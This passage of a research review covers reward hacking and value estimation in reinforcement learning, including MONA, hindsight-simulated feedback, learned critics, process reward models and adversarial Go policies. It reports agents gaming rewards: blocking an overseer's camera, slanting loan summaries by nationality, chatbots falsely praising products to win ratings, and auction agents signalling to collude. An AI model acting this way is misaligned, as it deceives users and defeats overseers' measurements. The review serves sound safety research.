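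They then made the overseer less accurate by adding random noise to her ratings. Agents with a one-step horizon solved the task less often, and needed a longer horizon to compensate. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which agents performed well without hacking. In the noisiest runs, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, nearly as large as the one-point reward for a box. Such ratings presumably tell the agent almost nothing about which move to make next, so it has to look far enough ahead to find the real reward.

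Agents given no approval also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but they hacked less than agents given very noisy approval, so a bad estimate can be worse than none. These results fit the idea that the short horizon keeps agents safe and approval makes them competent. But the noise was independent random error, so the experiment doesn't test the shared errors that Ngo worried about.

The right horizon also depends on how many steps the hack takes. In another version of the experiment, the agent had to use one, two or three translucent boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. In a real task nobody knows the length of the shortest hack, so Farquhar and colleagues advise choosing the horizon conservatively.

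These runs used value iteration, which calculates the best action for every situation in the grid. The researchers also trained neural networks with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method that learns from experience. They averaged ten runs of each kind. Ordinary training again led to hacking, and MONA led to the intended behaviour.

They also started MONA training from a network that always hacked, and the network unlearned the hack in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. This suggests that MONA removes the incentive to hack. In the other runs, MONA might have worked only because its agents rarely came across the hack, but this network was already using it when training began.

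### An auction without collusion

Farquhar and colleagues also report an experiment that didn't work out. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each had a private limit price and earned the difference between this limit and what it paid. Each agent had the higher limit in exactly half of the auctions, so the two could do very well by taking turns to win for a penny. The researchers expected ordinary training to lead to this arrangement, and MONA, which learned from one auction at a time, to lead to honest bidding up to the limit.

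Both MONA and ordinary training produced honest bidding. During ordinary training, the agents often experimented with collusion. They told each other their limits, hinted that they wouldn't bid aggressively that round, or opened with a bid of 0.0001 if their limit was high and 0.01 if it was low. Their rewards rose when they did this, but they always drifted back to competing. The researchers suspect that the learning setup kept collusion from lasting, because the episodes were much longer than in the other language-model tasks and both agents were changing at the same time.

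The auction therefore provides no evidence for or against MONA, since there was no lasting hack to prevent. It also suggests caution about the other results. The researchers designed their environments to bring out reward hacking, so the experiments can show that a hack is possible and that MONA removes it, but not how often ordinary training would lead to such a hack elsewhere.

### Approval from a frozen model

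The clearest evidence against approval that depends on outcomes comes from a variant of the loan experiment. The agent still learned from one step at a time, but the researchers rated each summary by giving it to a frozen model, letting that model accept or reject the loan, and using the reward for its decision as the approval. This setup is item 4, with the frozen model in place of the overseer.

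The method has some appeal because the approval reflects what a summary leads to, so nobody has to guess its effects. The agent also can't develop a private code with its later self, because another model makes the decision and never learns the code.

Hacking returned anyway. The agent learned to express nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model acted on that tone because it treats a gloomy summary as a reason to refuse. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the decisions changed. The case of an English applicant shows why. Her income exceeds her expenses, so her finances look sound, but her label is "reject". The table assumes that the frozen model follows the tone of the summary.

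| Summary | Frozen model's decision | Approval from the monitor | Approval from the frozen model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Accept | 0 | −1 |
| Gloomy | Reject | 0 | +1 |

Slanting this summary gains the agent 2 points if the approval comes from the frozen model's result, and nothing if it comes only from the monitor. About 30% of applicants have finances that point the wrong way, so an agent that successfully slants all their summaries can raise its average from 0.4 to 1.

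The horizon was as short as in the successful runs, but the later reward still affected training through the approval, as it did with the correct prediction of quiet days. Freezing the second model removed only the hacks that require it to learn a code. Hacks that use tone still worked, because they only need a reader that responds to tone in the usual way.

A careful human might not do better than the frozen model, because each summary is plausible on its own and the slant is visible only when someone compares two applicants who differ in nothing but nationality. A loan officer could complete the hack without knowing it. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should reflect whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not what it leads to. They tested this exact setup in one environment with one model, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

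### Raters who see a simulated outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recommend nearly the opposite. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method in which people compare a chatbot's answers and the chatbot learns to produce the kind they prefer. If the value of an answer depends on what the user does next, the rater has to predict the consequences. The chatbot can then earn a better rating by making this prediction too optimistic.

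Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation shows the rater a plausible outcome before asking for feedback. A language model simulates what would follow from the user's decision. The simulation may be wrong, but the chatbot's claims can't influence it if the prompt leaves out the conversation. A chatbot therefore gains nothing by falsely calling a television 8K if the simulated buyer unpacks it and finds out.

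The main test is a simulated shop. A customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the features of the three products. The true utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the customer buys a product that doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase has a utility of 1.

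Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, played the customer and the rater, and simulated the outcomes, so no people took part in the training. It compared pairs of conversations, and the researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train smaller chatbots. With immediate feedback, the rater judged the conversation as soon as it ended, while with hindsight it first learned the outcome, such as whether the product met the requirement. The results below are for a chatbot built on Llama-2-7B and trained with PPO. Satisfaction scores range from −1 to 1.

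| Feedback during training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own base model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

After training with immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but would have been much better off buying nothing. Training with hindsight made the utility positive, even with a simulator about a tenth of the size. A utility of 0.18 is still only modestly better than buying nothing. The pattern was the same with an offline training method and in two other settings, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

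The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with two versions of a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 right after their decision and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

| Chatbot trained with | First rating | Later rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
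| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings are nearly equal, so a company looking only at these could not tell which chatbot was misleading its customers. The improvement also extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight feedback.

Liang and colleagues also prove that ratings become more reliable as the rater sees more of the future. If she sees $N$ further steps, the steps she doesn't see can change the difference in utility between two options by at most

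$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards. For γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, this is 11.4 after ten steps and 0.11 after a hundred. In the shop a single step reveals nearly everything that matters, but in a task that unfolds over months the simulation would have to run for a long time. Liang and colleagues concede that complex tasks with many stages will need a more adaptive kind of simulation.

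### Why outcomes helped in the shop and hurt in the loan task

Hindsight simulation is also closest to item 4, because someone other than the agent completes the episode in a simulator. So the same kind of approval brought hacking back in the loan task but reduced deception in the shop.

The two studies address different failures. Liang and colleagues examine a single-step hack, in which one misleading conversation earns a high rating. MONA doesn't prevent such hacks. In the frozen-model experiment, an early action set up a later one, and the reward for the later action also reinforced the early one. The shop has no long sequence of actions in which such a plan could develop.

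Hindsight corrects a mistaken prediction but not a mistaken idea of what counts as a good result. In the shop, the rater saw whether the product met the customer's requirement, which is what the customer wanted to know. If the shop had scored its chatbot by sales, simulating the outcome would have encouraged the same lies. In the loan task, the label rewarded decisions that the researchers considered unfair, so knowing the result made the approval worse.

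For strongly superhuman systems, Farquhar and colleagues think it safer to keep outcomes out of the approval and to address single-step deception in other ways, such as giving overseers AI assistance. Their argument is strongest where people distrust the measure of success. Where the outcome is easy to verify and depends on one decision, as in the shop, the evidence favours giving approval in hindsight. Neither study includes a task with both weaknesses, though most interesting tasks for an agent probably have both.

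### A reproduction and a learned overseer

In the camera grid, the overseer's ratings came from an exact calculation, but a practical system would need a learned model to supply them. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), the independent researcher Nathan Heath checked the original result and then tried using a learned model for the approval.

The check confirms the contrast between the two methods. In the MONA team's released data from its PPO runs, the ordinarily trained agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent with exact approval never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. Heath reran the simpler value-iteration experiment, but these percentages do not come from new training runs.

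For the learned overseer, he trained two simple classifiers on recorded moves. One estimates the probability that a move belongs to intended behaviour, and the other estimates the probability that it belongs to a hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second. This method doesn't fit any of the six constructions exactly, because the ratings rely on experience with earlier actions but not on the outcome of the present one. It also requires someone to label past runs as hacked or intended. MONA is meant for cases where nobody can do this reliably, so the experiment tests a somewhat easier problem.

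| | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval (released data) | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. The agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. That could be as few as 31 episodes, since each lasts up to 50 moves. In about 88% of cases the agent neither hacked nor did what it should, and an agent that can hardly push one box into a hole can't carry out a more complicated plan to push in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* acknowledges this and also notes that most of its results come from a single run.

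With longer training, the agent might learn the task from the imperfect ratings, or it might find the situations where the classifiers are wrong. Running the same code for a million steps would be an easy way to see which happens, at least for this small grid.

### Newer language models in gridworlds

None of these studies tests MONA at scale on a current language model. The two original language-model tasks have only two steps each and use a model from 2024, and the longer experiments take place on a grid.

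In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on longer tasks where the measured reward differs from the intended one, though they didn't test MONA. The tasks were text versions of well-known safety gridworlds. In one, a boat is supposed to complete laps of a track and earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. Models of every size learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest earned about 22 points of measured reward but ended with an intended score near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps.

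Before training, the models did badly by both standards, and the gap between the two appeared only after training. Çağatan and Zhao explain the gap as a failure of exploration, because the models were competent enough to find a nearby reward at once and never tried anything else. They also tested a method that credits each step separately by comparing actions taken from the same situation, but it made no difference in the two gridworlds where they tried it.

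In the coding and loan experiments, ordinary training similarly led to hacking, even though every step had its own score. Feedback on individual steps is therefore not enough if the agent can still pursue the wrong reward. A short horizon might not have been enough on the boat track either, because crossing the arrow gives an immediate reward. An overseer's approval for continuing along the track would have to be greater than that reward.

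## Measurements of learned value functions in language-model agents and in Go

An overseer can't rate the millions of actions in a large training run, so reinforcement learning has long relied on critics, which learn to predict results from the agent's own experience. Researchers can check a critic's prediction by stopping the agent mid-task, letting it finish many times from that point, and comparing the average result with the prediction.

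### How a critic learns and what it does in training

A critic can learn from the outcomes of complete episodes. If the agent reaches similar situations ten times and goes on to succeed in four of them, the critic learns to predict 0.4. These outcomes are right on average as training targets, but each one is either 0 or 1, so the critic needs many episodes to estimate the success rate accurately.

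A critic can also learn from its own later predictions. The target is the next reward plus the discounted prediction for the next situation, as in the Bellman equation. This target is available after a single step and depends less on chance than the complete return, but if the prediction for the next situation is too high, the critic will learn to predict too high a value for the present one too. Many methods mix the two kinds of target, with a setting λ that runs from 0 (only the one-step target) to 1 (only the complete return).

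PPO, the standard method from the camera-grid experiments, uses the critic's predictions to give credit to single actions. The basic quantity is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, this is the change in the predicted chance of success. An action that raises the prediction from 40% to 60% gets a credit of 0.2, and training makes the action more likely. With λ above 0, later changes in the prediction also count towards the credit.

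Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular alternative, has no critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and every action in an attempt gets the same credit, based on how that attempt's reward compares with the group average. A serious mistake in a successful attempt therefore gets as much credit as the action that corrected it.

Unlike an overseer's approval, a critic in this role is not part of the reward. With λ = 1, the credit for an action is the complete return minus $V(s_t)$, which doesn't depend on the action the agent chose. Errors in the critic therefore make learning noisier without changing which behaviour earns the most reward. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that this makes critics resistant to reward hacking. But such a critic doesn't protect against a wrong reward, so the maintenance agent would learn to mute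 its alarm however good its critic was.

### Predicting returns and ranking actions

Researchers grade critics in two ways. *Explained variance* measures how well the predictions follow the actual returns:

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{return} - \text{prediction})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{return})}$$

A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. *Ranking accuracy* is how often the critic gives the better of two actions the higher value, with guessing at 50%.

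A critic can explain most of the variance in success rates and still fail to rank actions. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a success rate of about 90%, and half are hard, with a rate of about 10%. In every situation, one action raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points and another lowers it by 2. A critic that only separates easy tasks from hard ones will predict 90% or 10%, which explains more than 99% of the variance in the true chances. But it gives both actions the same value, so the agent can't use it to choose between them.

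### Critics on household and shopping tasks

Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, applied both measures to ordinary PPO critics for language-model agents on two sets of tasks. In ALFWorld, the agent uses text commands to do household chores such as heating or cleaning an object. In WebShop, it searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits a description.

The researchers stopped the agent at many points, sampled several next actions at each, and let the agent finish the task several times after each action. They ranked the actions from best to worst by average result and compared this ranking with the critic's. They then split the stopping points into thirds by the number of steps remaining.

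In both sets of tasks, explained variance was lower in the third farthest from the end than in the third nearest it. Ranking accuracy was also lower in the farthest third, where it was close to chance. The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't list the values. Ranking improved during training, but not steadily, and the critic's error fell and then rose.

Part of this decline may come from noise in the measured success rates used to judge the critic. Early in a task, most actions probably change the chance of success only slightly, and an average over a few attempts is too noisy to show such small differences. If two actions lead to success 50% and 55% of the time, and the agent attempts the rest of the task eight times after each, even a perfect critic would agree with the measured order only about 58% of the time. An accuracy near 50% therefore doesn't prove that the critic ranks early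 actions badly. Finding out whether it does would take more attempts per action.

The proposed repair, SCALE, gives the critic a second output, the probability that the agent will complete the task. An action gets extra credit if this probability rises afterward and loses credit if it falls, with later changes counting for less. The size of this adjustment depends on how reliable the predictions currently are, measured as the product of two scores between 0 and 1. The first is the explained variance, and the second compares the critic's Brier score (the average squared error of its predicted probabilities) with the Brier score of always guessing the average success rate.

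For example, if half of the attempts succeed, the constant guess has a Brier score of 0.25. A critic without systematic bias and with a Brier score of 0.15 gets 0.4 on both scores, so its extra credit has a weight of 0.16. The two scores are always equal when a critic has no systematic bias, so the method in effect squares one measure of reliability, which gives a mediocre critic's extra credit a low weight.

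Agents trained with SCALE completed more tasks than those trained with ordinary PPO. The table gives success rates in percent for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model. ScienceWorld, the third set of tasks, consists of simple text-based science experiments.

| Tasks and model size | PPO | Best other method | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | 54.4 | 91.4 | 93.4 |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 80.4 | 94.5 | 97.4 |
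| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 51.5 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 68.7 | 79.7 | 83.8 |
| ScienceWorld, 1.5 billion | 10.9 | 45.3 | 46.8 |
| ScienceWorld, 7 billion | 24.0 | 64.3 | 66.5 |

The improvement over PPO is large, but the lead over the best other method is only 1.5 to 4.1 points. The repair improved both explained variance and task success. It is less clear whether it improved ranking, because Liu and colleagues say that it did but present ranking results only for ordinary critics.

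It is also uncertain how much of the gain comes from predicting success. On a set of tasks that require calling software functions, the full method scored 51.75 and PPO scored 36.25. Removing the success output should leave ordinary PPO, according to the paper's equations, but that version scored 43.25, so something else in the implementation probably contributed. Keeping the output but not using it for credit gave 46.25, so learning to predict success may help the critic even without that use.

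Agents can also succeed on these tasks without a learned critic. The method in *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the program that determines whether the agent has succeeded, and gives extra credit to actions that it can link to one of that program's checks. With the smaller model, it scored slightly worse than SCALE on ALFWorld (91.0%) and better on WebShop (81.7%).

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the agent's own language model to assign credit to actions after a success. An action gets more credit if the model rates it as more likely when given how the episode ended. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this method succeeded on 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO, and on 73.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 66.1%. These success rates don't show whether the credit itself was accurate.

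A critic that learns to predict success also learns the benchmark's definition of success. On ScienceWorld, an episode counts as successful if it ends with a score above zero, even if it ends only because the agent ran out of steps. Liu and colleagues call this measure loose and apply it to every method. But a perfect critic would learn to predict it, and so might give a high value to a plan that completes one part of an experiment and then wastes time.

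### Fresh rollouts in place of a critic

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) had already reported similar weaknesses in mathematics, where each step is a piece of reasoning. The critics often misjudged unfinished solutions and were barely better than chance at ranking possible next steps. The paper also reports that most steps hardly change the model's chance of solving the problem, so a critic has to pick out the few that do.

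Their remedy was to remove the critic. A language model working on a text problem can return to any earlier point, because the situation consists only of the text so far. VinePPO feeds an unfinished solution back into the model, lets it write several complete continuations, and uses their average reward as the value:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k)$$

Here $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$ are the continuations, and $R$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The estimate is right on average for any number of continuations, but it is noisy when there are few. With four continuations and a true success rate of 50%, its standard deviation is 25 percentage points. These random errors average out over many training examples, unlike a critic's systematic errors.

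VinePPO improved the value estimates. It also solved more test problems than PPO and the methods without a critic, across two language models and two sets of mathematics problems. At the same training accuracy, it did better on the test problems than other methods, which suggests that it learned more general skills from the same material.

Writing the extra continuations makes each round of training slower, but VinePPO needed fewer rounds and reached the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. Using their own settings, Shan and colleagues estimate that a round of VinePPO takes about 4.3 times as much computation as a round of PPO.

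Fresh rollouts need an environment that can return to an earlier state. This is easy for a mathematics problem and possible in a simulator, but an agent can't take back an email to see what would have happened with a different one. Rollouts can also be slow for agents that act over many steps. In *ProAct*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter model took 3 to 6 seconds to choose one move in a game, so they had a program that moves at random finish the games instead. The resulting estimate takes little compute and has little noise if the program plays enough games, but it measures how well a random player would do from that position.

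Value estimates from random play are good enough if positions that are better for a random player are also better for a strong one. This seems to hold in the sliding-tile game 2048 and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where Yu and colleagues found that such estimates made training more stable. Their complete method, which also trains the model on examples from a search, beat all the open models they compared it with. But the estimates could fail in Sokoban, because a puzzle may have only one solution, which a random player would hardly ever find.

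VinePPO's estimates also depend entirely on outcomes, so if the reward is wrong, more rollouts only measure the wrong thing more accurately.

### Critics that reason in words

An ordinary critic reads the situation and immediately outputs a number, which Shan and colleagues argue is part of the problem. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of computations in sequence, and under a standard assumption in complexity theory, some value functions need more. If this limit is the main obstacle for critics, a larger network won't help much, but a critic that first writes out its reasoning could do better.

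They tested this by training critics of different sizes, ten times each, to predict whether a fixed language model with 8 billion parameters would solve a mathematics problem from a given point. Ordinary critics with 14 billion parameters were hardly more accurate than ones with 0.6 billion, and their results varied a good deal between runs. Critics that reasoned in words were more accurate at every size, improved with size, and varied less. These results fit the theory but don't prove it, because the reasoning critics also differed in their kind of output and training method.

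The reasoning critic assesses how hard the problem is, looks for progress and errors, and then rates the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. It also receives the agent's size and average success rate, because the value depends on which agent will finish the task. GPT-5 estimated the smaller model's chances poorly, with a mean squared error of 0.129 with this information and 0.164 without it. The reasoning critic, trained on actual outcomes, had an error of 0.051.

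The researchers also measured how often each critic gave its highest score to the best of several possible next passages.

| Number of candidates | Guessing | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The reasoning critic is clearly better than the ordinary critic, but it still picks the worse of two candidates 29% of the time. Its advantage was largest on problems unlike those in its training. Its mean squared error was 20% lower than the ordinary critic's on familiar problems and 53% lower on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. This matters because an agent that learns will move beyond the situations its critic was trained on.

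The evidence that the reasoning critic improves task results is weaker. In the only run with the reasoning critic, the trained agent averaged 51.9% on six mathematics tests. Three runs with an ordinary critic averaged 50.4%, 51.2% and 50.9%, and three with GRPO averaged 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5%. The reasoning critic's lead over the best ordinary-critic run is 0.7 points, about as much as the three ordinary-critic runs differ from each other. Most of the gain came from two of the six tests.

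Each round of training also took about twice as much computation as PPO. The reasoning critic greatly improved the value estimates, in both accuracy and ranking, but probably improved task success only a little, at least on these problems.

Another advantage of a reasoning critic is that people can read why it gives a low value. In an example from the paper, the agent wrongly dismisses a valid solution, and the critic's estimate drops from 0.6 to 0.1 with an explanation of the mistake. Shan and colleagues give only this one example and don't test whether the written reasons generally match what determines the estimate.

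### Scores for single reasoning steps

Critics predict whether an attempt will succeed, while a process reward model scores whether each step of a solution is correct. Such scoring is closer to an overseer's approval because a step can be scored without waiting for the final answer. Uesato and others studied this kind of feedback in 2022. In 2023, Lightman and others introduced PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked each step of mathematical solutions as correct or incorrect.

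Such models are good at choosing between finished answers. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained one on PRM800K and used it to pick the best of 1,024 answers to each problem in a standard set. The chosen answers were correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer and 42.4% for a single answer.

Training an agent on the scores is much harder. Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. They attribute this difficulty to the usual practice of adding up the scores of all steps. Their scoring model gave high scores to steps that plan or restate the problem. Because the agent could get a high total from these steps alone, it learned to write nothing else and never solve the problem, and training collapsed almost at once.

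Their method, PURE, values an answer by its lowest-scoring step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get nothing. Invented scores show the difference:

| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct solution steps | 0.8 each | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Six planning steps, then a wrong solution step | 0.9 each, then −1 | 4.4 | −1 |
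| Six planning steps and no solution | 0.9 each | 5.4 | 0.9 |

Summing the step scores gives both bad answers a higher reward than the good one. If the reward is the lowest step score instead, planning steps can no longer make up for a mistake. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, compares this to judging a chain by its weakest link. But taking the lowest score doesn't correct the scoring model's preference for planning, and in the example the answer with no solution still scores higher than the good one, though by 0.1 instead of 3.0.

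The experiments were consistent with this. Agents trained only on step scores, using the lowest score, did about as well as agents trained on correct final answers and needed only 30% as many training steps. Exploitation became much rarer but didn't disappear. Besides planning without solving, Cheng and colleagues saw answers with only one step or none. The lowest score can't rise as an answer gets longer, so using it doesn't discourage very short answers.

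The best agent, which also received a reward for correct final answers on 10% of the problems, averaged 53.3% on five mathematics tests. Final-answer rewards also had a weakness, because long, repetitive texts that the checking program wrongly accepted as correct could ruin the training within five updates.

A short horizon would not have prevented the planning exploit, because the exploit succeeds in a single step. An agent that considers only the score of its next step would always choose another planning step scored at 0.9 over a solution step scored at 0.8. Preventing the exploit requires a better scoring model or a check on the final result.

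### Search and value estimates in Go

In Go the reward is exactly right, so a bad move shows an error in the estimate or the search, not in the goal. Modern Go programs combine a policy network that suggests moves, a value network that estimates who will win, and a search that tries out sequences of the suggested moves and evaluates the resulting positions. The search can correct the networks' outputs, since a move that looks good at first may look bad a few moves later.

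*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which has to learn even the model that its search uses. The model only has to predict what matters for choosing a move, such as the value of the positions that follow, and doesn't need to reproduce the board.

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) separates three uses of search in MuZero. During training, search produces better targets for the networks and chooses moves, which gives the networks better games to learn from. After training, it chooses moves during play. The researchers switched these uses on and off in different combinations and found that search helped mostly by improving the targets and the training games. A shallow search was often enough. Searching during tests on unfamiliar mazes helped trained agents only slightly.

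So search may still account for much of an agent's skill after the agent stops searching, because training has built the results into its networks. Switching off the search after training would remove the visible planning but leave most of what the agent learned from it, including any exploits the search had found.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) gives one reason why more search doesn't always help. MuZero's model was often inaccurate for strategies unlike those that produced its training data, and planning from scratch with it didn't work well. The policy network's suggestions keep the search close to familiar play, where the model is more accurate. This avoids errors but makes it harder to find something new, and pessimistic estimates involve the same trade-off.

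*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) examined the model's internal states by training it to turn them back into pictures of the board. In Go the pictures were clear. Stones appeared in the wrong place only in a ko, a situation where players could recapture the same stone forever if the rules allowed it, and only when the training gave the pictures little weight. A model can therefore represent the board well and still misjudge an unfamiliar strategy.

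### Opponents trained to find weaknesses

Programs that play better than any human can still make large errors in positions that normal play never reaches. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. One of these opponents won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, although its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's.

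The opponent that beats KataGo plays badly and loses even to human amateurs. It wins by creating strange positions in which KataGo's policy network passes too early, while the opponent is still ahead on points. This works partly because the scoring rules, which are common in computer Go, count stones that human players would normally agree to remove. The attack is therefore better evidence of a flaw in KataGo's move suggestions than of an error in estimating who controls the board.

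A little search protected KataGo much better against an opponent that didn't account for it. When KataGo examined eight positions per move, an opponent that ignored this search won 15% of the games, while one that simulated it won 88%. Eight positions are very few, and this opponent had trained only against KataGo without search. But the same project found another attack that works even when KataGo plays at superhuman strength. The opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. If the value network misjudges the ring, more search makes KataGo harder to beat but doesn't remove the mistake.

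Like these opponents, an agent that trains against a critic or an overseer's ratings can succeed without being better than the evaluator at the task, as long as it finds situations where the evaluator is wrong. KataGo's record against ordinary players didn't reveal this weakness, because ordinary players don't look for such situations.

KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the ring attack to its training, which made it partly resistant. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the ring attack.

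## Track records: forecasts as estimates of long-run value

A critic learns from finished episodes, so it helps little with a single decision whose effects will take ten years to appear. People still forecast such effects, and a forecaster who has answered hundreds of shorter-term questions has a record that anyone can check. It is much less clear how well a good record on short-term questions predicts accuracy on long-term ones.

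### From probabilities to a value estimate

To turn forecasts into a value estimate, someone first lists the outcomes that matter. A forecaster gives the probability of each outcome $o$ under each action $a$, and the owner of the decision weights each outcome by how good it is, $u(o)$:

$$\hat Q(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,u(o)$$

Suppose the owner of the machine with the alarm values a year of normal running at 10, a short stoppage at 0 and serious damage at −100.

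| Action | Normal running | Short stoppage | Serious damage | Value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the fault | 90% | 9% | 1% | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| Mute the alarm | 60% | 20% | 20% | 6 − 20 = −14 |

The forecaster supplies only the probabilities, so people can score her forecasts later even if they disagree with the owner about what is good. But she answers only the questions on the list, and questions about quiet days would again have favoured muting.

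*AI Safety* (2026) describes the same procedure for an AI agent that plans to install a software patch. A separate predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the weakness it targets, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The Brier score, which SCALE used to weigh its critic's predictions, is the average of $(f-x)^2$, where $f$ is the stated probability and $x$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

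Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If 12% of the countries on a list will acquire nuclear weapons, a forecaster who says 12% for each of them is perfectly calibrated and has no idea which ones to worry about. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, therefore split the score into parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} + \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution}$$

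Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates the events that will happen from those that won't.

A good Brier score is weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate the chance of rare disasters. Suppose the true chance of serious damage after a repair is 1% and the forecaster says 0.1%. On average, this mistake worsens her score on that question by $(0.01-0.001)^2$, or about 0.00008, which is too small for any tournament to detect. But if the damage has a value of −10,000, her value estimate is too high by 90.

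Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such risks, in which the forecaster's penalty is −ln of the probability she gave to what happened. If the damage occurs, the penalty is 4.6 for a forecast of 1% and 6.9 for a forecast of 0.1%, whereas the Brier scores would be almost equal at 0.98 and 1.00. Even the logarithmic score doesn't clearly separate the two forecasters unless the damage occurs.

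### Accuracy over 5, 10 and 25 years

Forecasts are less accurate for more distant events, but some people's accuracy falls less than others'. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and others compared ordinary forecasters with *superforecasters*, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the study found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead.

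Far less data exists on longer periods. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and other educated forecasters how likely it was that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. By 2022, the outcomes of all these questions were known.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions where the change happened within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
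| Average Brier score of specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average Brier score of non-specialists | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Rise in the Brier score per extra year | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Moving from a 5-year to a 25-year question added about 0.04 to the score for nuclear weapons and 0.10 to the score for borders. In both fields, specialists beat a rule that always predicted the true frequency of change, a frequency nobody could have known in advance. They outperformed non-specialists only on nuclear weapons, where their resolution was twice as high. Both groups were well calibrated in both fields, so nobody could have told from calibration where expertise helped.

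These results show that forecasting 25 years ahead is not always hopeless, but they support little more than that. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. They answered in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also asked about things that change slowly, and they describe their method as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

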